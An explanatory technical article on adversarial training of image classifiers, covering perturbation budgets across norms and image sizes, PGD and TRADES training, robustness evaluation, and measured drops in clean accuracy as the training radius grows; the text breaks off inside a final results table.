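# How the size of the perturbation budget affects the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models

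## Adversarial training and its perturbation budget

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone deliberately alters an image slightly. Before training, the developer chooses the largest alteration the classifier should withstand. This size is called the perturbation budget, or radius, and is written ε. An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than it would have made after standard training, which uses only unmodified images. At the budgets most papers use, accuracy on unaltered images falls by several percentage points, while at very small budgets the loss can vanish or turn into a gain.

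Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples. When a network classifies an image correctly, there is very often another image that looks identical to a person but that the network gets wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, point out that networks misclassify such images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. The direction of the change therefore matters, and an attacker who can compute the network's gradients can find a direction that causes an error for nearly any image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a network with standard training that classifies 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as dog and truck. When an attacker may change every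 pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the same network gets 0.00% right.

The size of a perturbation can be measured with different norms. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. A radius of 0.5 means very different things in the two norms, as the next section explains. The ball of radius ε around an image contains all inputs within distance ε of it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a point in the ball around a correctly classified image that has all its pixel values between 0 and 1 and that the classifier assigns to a different class.

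### The worst loss inside the ball

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average of a loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss is large when the network gives image x a low probability of belonging to its labelled class y. Adversarial training swaps the loss at each image for the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

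min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. The radius ε appears only in the constraint on δ. At ε = 0 no perturbation is allowed, and the formula reduces to standard training. As ε grows, the ball gains points and loses none, so for any given weights the worst loss inside it stays the same or rises. The effect on clean accuracy can't be determined from the formula alone, because the weights that do best at a larger ε might still do just as well on unmodified photographs.

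The label y in the formula stays the same for every point in the ball, which is correct only if no permitted change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. This assumption gets harder to defend as the radius grows.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network; Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that it is NP-hard. In practice, researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8, a step size of 2 and seven search steps, all on the 0 to 255 scale. The search begins at a random point in the ball, which might move a pixel value from 100 to 103. With the weights fixed, each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction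 that raises the loss. If that direction is up, the value goes from 103 to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. All 3,072 values of the image move at once. After the seventh step, the procedure computes the loss on the altered image with the original label and changes the weights to reduce that loss, treating the perturbation as a constant. The next time the same image is used, the search starts from a new random point.

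For an L2 radius, the step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length, rather than only its signs as in the L∞ version. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection scales all of it down to length ε instead of clipping each value separately.

Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at the perturbed input that the search finds. Danskin's theorem implies that this gradient is a valid direction for the outer problem if the input is a true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions fail for their networks, which are not smooth and for which PGD finds only approximate maxima. They defend the method with experiments instead. The loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training, and when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers.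 The restarts are decent evidence that gradient searches tend to reach similar losses, though they can't rule out worse points that such searches miss.

A small loss of clean accuracy means little if the robustness gained disappears under a stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using an attack that takes one large step and so needs little compute. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and the network still classified 74.5% of images correctly under the same one-step attack at radius 8. Under an attack that took many small steps at that radius, its accuracy was 3.0%.

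### TRADES and its weight

Much of the later literature uses a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a simple decomposition. A classifier fails under attack either because it already gets the clean image wrong, or because it gets the clean image right but a decision boundary runs through the ball. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues, with f(x) for the class probabilities that the network assigns to x, the loss is:

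L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they coincide. The left-hand term is the ordinary clean loss. The other term penalises predictions that change inside the ball, and the label does not occur in it, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball pays no penalty there. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy training will give up for constancy. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

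They also measured the effect of β. On CIFAR-10, with a small residual network and the L∞ radius fixed at 0.031, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the same change of β at radius 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Anyone comparing two TRADES models with different radii therefore has to check first that β is the same in both.

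### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may replace each image with any point in the ball around it. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only for a stated norm and radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the unmodified image.

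Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because an attack may fail only because it is weak, so reported robust accuracy is an upper bound. Croce and Hein traced many inflated figures to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and a loss whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and one works without gradients. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, measured robust accuracy fell by over ten points for 13 of them. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.61% for their main TRADES model on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of PGD, and RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack.

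*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Every model on a given leaderboard faces the same norm and radius. The leaderboards exclude designs that merely make gradients useless to an attacker, such as classifiers that randomise their answers.

The clean-accuracy drop is clean accuracy after standard training minus clean accuracy after adversarial training, with the same architecture and data. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a drop of 7.9 points.

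Papers often leave out the clean accuracy of a standard-trained model, and the measured loss depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this baseline for 186 robust models from RobustBench. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at L∞ 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy averages 12.01 points below that of the best standard model on record, but only 7.59 points below that of a standard model with a matched architecture. About half of the matches across all leaderboards use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the direct matches alone give a gap of 7.92 points, so the substitutes do not seem to distort the average much.

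A bigger worry is that many of the robust models were trained on extra images, while most of the matched standard models were not. Gowal and colleagues got 84.85% clean accuracy from ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 with CIFAR-10 alone, and 90.93% when they added images that another network had labelled. Bunzel's matched gap therefore probably understates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training alone.

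### The radius in training and the radius in testing

A model trained at one radius can be tested at others. Mądry and colleagues trained models at a single radius and attacked them at several. Below the training radius, the models did as well or better, as expected, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found that a network trained at one fixed radius ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a random radius for each image instead. The results probably differ because Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack, which always moves the full distance, so their network never trained on smaller perturbations.

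Changing the norm as well lowers a model's accuracy further. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, took a leaderboard model trained for L∞ 8/255 and attacked it in the L2 norm, with a radius large enough for the L2 ball to contain the L∞ ball. Accuracy fell below 5%. They call these perturbations only slightly different from those in training, but the difference seems larger than that, since an L2 radius of that size is at least twice the customary one.

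Clean accuracy is accuracy at test radius zero. To learn how it depends on the budget, one keeps the test radius at zero and varies the radius in training. Most published models are no help with this, because they cluster at a few customary values:

| Dataset | Customary L∞ radius | Customary L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | none in general use |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 3.0 |

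The L2 radius for ImageNet is a convention in research papers, and RobustBench has no leaderboard for it. Croce and colleagues say they took their radii from the literature, where the aim was that the true label "should stay the same" for every ordinary input in the ball. The upper limit is clearer. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can withstand. The MNIST radius is more than half of that limit.

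*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares a standard ImageNet network with networks adversarially trained at five L∞ radii, from 0.5/255 to 8/255, by testing how useful their features are on another dataset. When the features of a 50-layer network were frozen and only a new final classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 78.16% for the standard network and 93.68% for the one trained at 8/255, so a larger radius does not simply make a network's features worse.

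Clean accuracy depends on β, extra data, the architecture and the strength of the search as well as the training radius, so a robust model's lower clean accuracy is not necessarily caused by its radius. The question is how much of the loss remains when only the training radius changes, and how a larger ball around each training image leads to errors on unperturbed images.

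## What a radius means under different norms and image sizes

To interpret a radius, a reader needs to know the norm, the number of values in the image and the scale of the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is numerically about sixteen times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, yet the L∞ budget lets an attacker move an image more than three times as far in L2 distance.

### Converting between L∞ and L2

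Let d be the number of values in an image. A colour image has three values per pixel, so d is three times the number of pixels. In an L∞ ball of radius ε, no entry of the perturbation δ exceeds ε in size. The sum of the squared entries is therefore at most d·ε², which gives:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d

The two sides are equal when every value moves by exactly ε, up or down. These points are the corners of the L∞ ball, which is a cube. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but if ε is at most 0.5, every value can move by ε in at least one direction, so at least one corner is always available.

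A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a perturbation within an L∞ radius of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. The table gives the same calculation for the other common radii, and its last column converts each L2 radius to an L∞ radius by dividing it by √d.

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | L∞ radius | Farthest point in L2 | L2 radius | Change per value if spread evenly |
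|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | none in general use | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |

An attacker can spread an L2 budget evenly or concentrate it on a few values. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by 2.3/255 each, 254 of them by 8/255 each, or a single value by 0.5. The first two changes also fit inside the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the third doesn't. That L∞ ball also contains points at L2 distances up to 1.74, so neither budget includes the other.

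Strong attacks tend to produce perturbations near the corner distance ε√d. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) consider only the corners of the L∞ ball, observing that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. A point drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 ball typically lies at distance ε√(d/3), or about 1.0. The perturbations in adversarial training are therefore considerably longer than random noise within the same limit.

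The L2 radius that covers an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 is √d · 8/255, where d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. Hagai and Weiss give this formula but describe d as the number of pixels, which is an easy mistake to make. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which would make the radius 1.0, but covering the ball in all three colour channels requires a radius of 1.74.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a general rule for matching radii across norms, ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the factor √d again. This scaling also keeps constant the ratio of the image's L2 length to the perturbation's. The paper suggests that a constant ratio could correspond to constant visibility, but only as an order of magnitude, because the eye is more sensitive to some patterns than to others.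 Perturbations of equal length can also differ in whether they change the true label.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule on small CIFAR-10 networks. When they plotted clean accuracy and vulnerability against the rescaled training radius, the curves for L∞ and L2 training nearly coincided, and they inferred that training against one norm also protects against the other. This is hard to reconcile with the L∞ 8/255 model that Hagai and Weiss attacked, which failed almost completely at an L2 radius no larger than the matched one. The most likely reason is that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked with only 0.5% of the pixel range, less than a sixth of 8/255, and their argument relies on the loss being nearly linear over such short distances. The rule is therefore safer for comparing budget sizes than for predicting the drop in clean accuracy, which differs between norms even in simple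 Gaussian models.

### Enlarging an image by copying pixels

Suppose we enlarge two images by replacing each pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels. Each squared difference between the images now occurs k² times, so the L2 distance grows by a factor of √(k²) = k. The L∞ distance stays the same because the largest single difference does not change.

Scaling an image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies each side by k = 7. An L2 radius of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, while an L∞ radius of 8/255 stays the same. By this conversion, the customary L2 radius for ImageNet, 3.0, is equivalent to 0.43 at CIFAR-10 size, slightly smaller than CIFAR-10's 0.5. In L∞, the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one.

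An attacker can change each copy of a pixel separately in the enlarged image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that this extra freedom does not affect the best robustness any classifier can achieve. If every classifier of the original images has adversarial examples within L2 radius ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged images has them within kε for at least that share, and the converse holds.

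When an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a k × k block, an attacker can copy a perturbation the same way, which multiplies its L2 length by k. The defender can average each block before classifying. Because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, this divides the L2 length of any perturbation by at least k. A perturbation of length kε on the large image therefore becomes one of length ε or less on the small image, where the original classifier is as robust to it as before. Averaging also can't increase the largest change to any pixel, so the same defence works in L∞ with the radius unchanged.

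Training doesn't necessarily produce this defence. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 112. After standard training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, each doubling of the side doubled the L2 radius needed to fool a given share of images, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The enlarged digits are no harder to classify robustly, so the extra weakness of the standard networks must have come from their training.

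Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace this weakness to the way networks start out. Take a single output neuron connected to d pixel values. Developers usually draw its initial weights at a typical size of 1/√d, so that the output keeps the same scale whatever the number of inputs. An L∞ attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the d small effects add up:

d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

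Random noise of the same size would change the output by only about ε, because most of its effects would cancel. An attacker can therefore change the output about √d times as much as noise does, which is roughly 55 times for CIFAR-10 images and 443 times for 256 × 256 colour images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d, but they did not allow for the smaller weights. The √d result is proved for a wide class of deep networks, but only with random initial weights, so experiments are needed to show what happens after training.

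They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They then trained a separate network for each size and each L∞ training radius, spacing out the filters to cover the same part of the picture at every size. With little or no adversarial training, vulnerability grew with √d. Larger training radii flattened this growth and eventually removed it. The curves of clean accuracy against L∞ training radius lay on top of one another for all four image sizes. An L∞ budget thus lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount at every size, at least when the extra pixels were copies.

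Training seems to correct the initial weakness only partly. Even without adversarial training, the gradients of the loss became independent of image size on the training images, but they kept growing with √d on test images. The theory also predicts that averaging layers inside the network should help. CIFAR-10 networks with such layers were harder to fool than networks that skipped values or took the largest one, but the difference was smaller than predicted.

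### Real photographs at higher resolution

A real photograph at 224 × 224 contains detail that its 32 × 32 version has lost. This detail may help a network tell two breeds of dog apart, and it may also include faint patterns that an attacker can alter with a small perturbation. Enlarging the 32 × 32 image by copying pixels adds no detail, so the factor of 7 converts distances correctly, but we can't infer from it whether an ImageNet classifier will be as robust at an L2 radius of 3.5 as a CIFAR-10 classifier is at 0.5.

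Some theorems seem to imply that large images are bound to be vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues consider images spread through the cube of all possible pixel values. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the cube, and suppose that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least:

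1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that later work corrected.) For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. The formula does not contain the number of pixels, so an L2 distance of 1 is enough at any resolution. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that distance changes each value by 0.66/255. The result is much weaker for L∞, where the same formula applies with ε as the largest change to one value. At 8/255 the lower bound on the probability is negative even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

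A guarantee of this sort also needs its norm stated. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, describes a result that guarantees adversarial examples with perturbations of order √d. In L2, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1], √d is the largest possible distance between two images, so a perturbation of that size is not small. If the distance instead counted altered values, √d would be about 55 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or less than 2%.

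The weak point of the cube theorem is U, because real images have an enormous density in the cube. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so the images occupy only a tiny part of it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. This condition isn't sufficient, because two tightly packed classes can still lie close together.

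Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether real images meet the theorem's condition. They estimated the volume of a box around each class in three datasets, at sizes from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the images grew. With their estimates in place of U, the theorem's guaranteed probability drops below zero. The volumes are rough, because many classes had only a few hundred original images and the calculation required generating tens of thousands of variants. But the margin is so wide that the theorem probably guarantees nothing about ordinary photographs.

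A comparison by Shafahi and colleagues also suggests that image content matters more than the number of pixels. An MNIST image enlarged to 56 × 56 has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and both datasets have ten classes. But the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool at the same L2 radii, with or without adversarial training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of image size more directly by training networks on a 12-class set they built from about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, both at 256 × 256 and shrunk to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with image size when adversarial training was weak. But adversarial training achieved a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so the added detail helped the network more than it helped the attacker.

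Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and images from ten image generators to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and trained each network on a single size. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The required change fell as resolution rose in all three datasets, even for the most robust network at each size, and they conclude that adversarial examples are easier to construct at higher resolutions.

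Whether this is right depends on how one measures distance. The most robust network for the food photographs was an adversarially trained 50-layer residual network at every size. Multiplying its mean squared change by d and taking the square root gives the L2 distance:

| Image size | Values per image (d) | Typical change per value | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
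| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

At higher resolution, the attacker needed a smaller change per value but a larger L2 perturbation. If the large photographs had been enlarged copies of the small ones, the best achievable L2 distance would have grown 6.25-fold, to 12.3, and the change per value would have stayed at 4.5/255. So higher resolution made this network somewhat less robust, though much less so than one would infer from the fall in squared change, from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵. But for an adversarially trained MobileNet that had to recognise which generator had made an image, L2 distance fell from 0.93 at 64 pixels to 0.32 at 400. Such a task probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail, which a small perturbation can alter.

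Differences in perturbation size and in the treatment of clean accuracy help reconcile these findings with the ImageNet experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used perturbations of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about 0.2/255, and counted clean accuracy as part of the result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left out images that were already misclassified when they measured the distance. When they included those images, the high-resolution networks sometimes did better under very small perturbations because of their higher clean accuracy, but fell behind under larger ones. High resolution can therefore help at a tiny radius even though it can hurt at customary radii.

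Neither experiment shows how clean accuracy at a commonly used budget changes with the resolution of real photographs. The 2026 networks were trained against an attack that had a practically unlimited budget and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, so there was no fixed radius. The ImageNet networks were trained at fixed radii, but the perturbations were tiny.

### The scale of the pixel values

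All the conversions so far assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Some papers keep the original scale of 0 to 255, on which the usual CIFAR-10 radius is 8. Others use −1 to 1, which doubles every radius.

Normalisation can also cause confusion about the size of a radius. Before training, developers often subtract the dataset's mean from each pixel value and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.157 in normalised units. A radius of 0.031 applied after normalisation is therefore only 1.6/255 on the ordinary scale, one fifth of what a reader would assume, and the model's clean accuracy will look surprisingly good for a budget of 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give their training radii in normalised units and their attack radii as percentages of the pixel range, and they include a note that the training radii must be multiplied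 by 0.2. Without such a note, readers may be unable to tell from the number which scale a paper uses.

If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, one normalised radius allows a different change in each channel. On the ordinary pixel scale, the L∞ ball becomes a box with unequal sides and the L2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, so no single radius describes either one exactly.

Theoretical papers may rescale the whole image. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* places all images inside an L2 ball of radius 1. Dividing CIFAR-10 images by 55.4 would do this and shrink the usual L2 radius of 0.5 to 0.009.

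### Comparing two published radii

1. Put both radii on the 0 to 1 scale. Divide by 255 if the pixel values run to 255, and multiply by the standard deviation if they are normalised.
2. If both radii are L∞, compare them directly, whatever the image sizes.
3. If both are L2 and the images differ in size, divide each radius by the square root of its d, counting every colour channel. CIFAR-10's 0.5 becomes 2.3/255 and ImageNet's 3.0 becomes 2.0/255.
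4. If the norms differ but the images have the same size, check whether one ball contains the other. The L2 ball contains the L∞ ball when the L2 radius is at least ε√d, and the L∞ ball contains the L2 ball when the L∞ radius is at least as large as the L2 radius. On CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 is a larger budget than L∞ 2/255, but neither larger nor smaller than L∞ 8/255.
5. If the datasets differ, treat equal converted radii as equal in size only. The clean accuracy lost at each must come from experiments on that dataset.

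## How clean accuracy falls as the training radius grows

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary adversarially trained network loses about 1.5 percentage points of clean accuracy for each extra 1/255 of L∞ radius between 2/255 and 4/255, and about 2.3 points for each extra 1/255 beyond 8/255. These rates come from experiments that change the training radius but keep the dataset, architecture and training method the same. Training often goes wrong at large radii, which makes it harder to tell how much of the loss there is unavoidable.

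In the fullest set of such runs, from 2022, researchers testing low-compute one-step training methods also trained comparison networks with ten-step PGD, at up to eight radii from 2/255 to 16/255. They repeated each run three times and used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes).

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared four training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255: PGD training, TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and friendly adversarial training. Before each update, AWP shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that training settles on weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack on an image soon after the network misclassifies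 it. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small residual network at every multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255.

The table shows how far clean accuracy fell in each experiment. It leaves out radii below 2/255, where the loss can vanish.

| Date | Norm | Dataset | Model and training | Radius (× 1/255) | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost per 1/255 | Source |
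|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10, PGD | 8 → 9.6 | 84.85 → 83.60 | 0.8 | Gowal and colleagues |
| 2020 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 and extra images | Wide ResNet-28-10, PGD | 8 → 9.6 | 90.93 → 89.39 | 1.0 | Gowal and colleagues |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD | 2 → 16 | 91.25 → 62.11 | 2.1 | Eight-radius runs |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10, PGD | 2 → 16 | 92.24 → 64.17 | 2.0 | Eight-radius runs |
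| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, PGD | 2 → 16 | 68.83 → 37.81 | 2.2 | Eight-radius runs |
| 2022 | L∞ | SVHN | ResNet-18, PGD | 2 → 12 | 95.92 → 80.08 | 1.6 | Eight-radius runs |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD | 8 → 16 | 81.12 → 64.93 | 2.0 | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, TRADES | 8 → 16 | 80.53 → 75.30 | 0.7 | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, AWP | 8 → 16 | 80.47 → 71.63 | 1.1 | Addepalli and colleagues |
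| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, friendly | 8 → 16 | 84.36 → 75.27 | 1.1 | Addepalli and colleagues |
| 2022 | L∞ | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD | 2 → 12 | 88.79 → 83.50 | 0.5 | Sridhar and colleagues |

When the radius used in PGD training grows from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy falls by 18.6 points in the eight-radius runs and by 16.2 points in the experiment by Addepalli and colleagues, so the two agree fairly well. The much smaller losses in the table mostly have other explanations. The figures from Sridhar and colleagues are doubtful, and the TRADES network trained at 16/255 did not become robust at that radius.

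### Whether the fall accelerates

On CIFAR-10, the small network in the eight-radius runs lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy for each 1/255 added to the training radius between 2/255 and 4/255. The rate then rose to 1.8 and then 2.0, and it stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 from 8/255 to 16/255. The standard deviation across repeated runs was at most 0.62 points, so the early rise is real, but the changes in the rate after 8/255 are too small to interpret.

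The acceleration is clearer on SVHN, where the loss of clean accuracy rose from 0.8 points per 1/255 of radius to 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 and finally 2.8 between 10/255 and 12/255. On CIFAR-100, the rate stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 and, if anything, fell.

The datasets look more alike if we divide each loss in accuracy by the accuracy before that step. The CIFAR-100 network lost 7.2% of its correct answers when the radius grew from 2/255 to 4/255, and 9.5% of those remaining when it grew from 14/255 to 16/255. The CIFAR-10 network lost 3.2% and 6.9% over the same two steps. On SVHN, the proportional loss rose from 1.6% to 6.6% by 12/255. The proportional loss therefore grows with the radius on all three datasets, and the CIFAR-100 curve looks straight partly because the network has fewer correct answers to lose at each step.

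CIFAR-100 is also harder even at a small training radius. Models trained at 2/255 had a robust accuracy at that radius of 51.51% on CIFAR-100 and 79.47% on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, more images probably lie near a decision boundary. If so, 2/255 is already a demanding radius, and clean accuracy would fall slowly only at smaller radii.

Clean accuracy keeps falling as the radius grows from 16/255 to 24/255. The same study tested a one-step method that adds random noise to the image before the step. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy stayed within about a point of ten-step PGD's at every radius up to 16/255. When the researchers trained with the one-step method at larger radii, clean accuracy fell from 63.18% at 16/255 to 51.63% at 20/255 and 40.16% at 24/255, compared with 10% for random guessing. The average drop over that range was 2.9 points per 1/255.

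A larger network raises clean accuracy at every radius, but accuracy still falls at nearly the same average rate. The wide network beat the small one by 1.0 point at 2/255 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points at the other radii. (On SVHN, the published figures for the two networks match almost digit for digit, which suggests a copying error, so the table includes only the small network.) Architecture can affect the rate more than size does. With the noisy one-step method, VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, lost 2.6 points per 1/255 between 4/255 and 16/255, while the small residual network lost 2.1.

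The length of training also affects clean accuracy at a given radius. With the noisy one-step method at 8/255, a network trained for 200 passes through the data finished with 83.18% clean accuracy and 36.56% robust accuracy. At its most robust point during training, it had 80.80% clean accuracy and 48.48% robust accuracy. Reporting the final version instead of the most robust one therefore raises clean accuracy by about 2.4 points, a difference as large as the effect of increasing the radius by 1/255.

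Gowal and colleagues trained a 70-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under both the L∞ and L2 norms, with the same settings and no extra images. Clean accuracy was 85.29% at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 90.90% at an L2 radius of 128/255 (about 0.5). That L2 budget, spread evenly, is only 2.3/255 per value, so it is not surprising that its clean accuracy is closer to what networks reach at small L∞ radii.

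### Training at a larger radius than the test

Developers sometimes train at a somewhat larger radius than they will test at, hoping to gain robustness. Gowal and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with radii of 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255, and tested every network at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% at the original radius to 51.65% and then 51.81%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 82.13%, then rose to 83.60%. Across ten networks trained at the original radius, the standard deviation was 1.20 points, so these two changes in clean accuracy could easily be noise.

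With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy fell more steadily, by 0.77 points at each of the two steps, against a standard deviation of 0.25. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.36 points over both steps. The loss of clean accuracy per 1/255 was less than half of the wide network's loss between 8/255 and 10/255 in the eight-radius runs. The extra images are probably not the main reason, because Gowal and colleagues' runs without them had a similarly low rate of loss. Gowal and colleagues also trained for longer and kept the most robust version of each network, which might account for some of the difference.

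This small increase in radius, to 9.6/255, brought ordinary adversarial training close to TRADES. It reached 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy, compared with 82.74% and 51.91% for TRADES at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues report that TRADES did not benefit similarly from a larger radius, and suggest that its weight β already controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

Larger increases are a bad bargain. In the same 2022 study as the eight-radius runs, the researchers trained with one-step methods at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and tested all the networks at 8/255:

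| One-step method | Trained at 8/255: clean / robust | Trained at 12/255: clean / robust | Trained at 16/255: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added noise | 80.58 / 48.12 | 71.46 / 50.23 | 63.18 / 46.46 |
| With a penalty on uneven gradients (GradAlign) | 81.90 / 48.14 | 73.29 / 50.60 | 61.30 / 46.67 |

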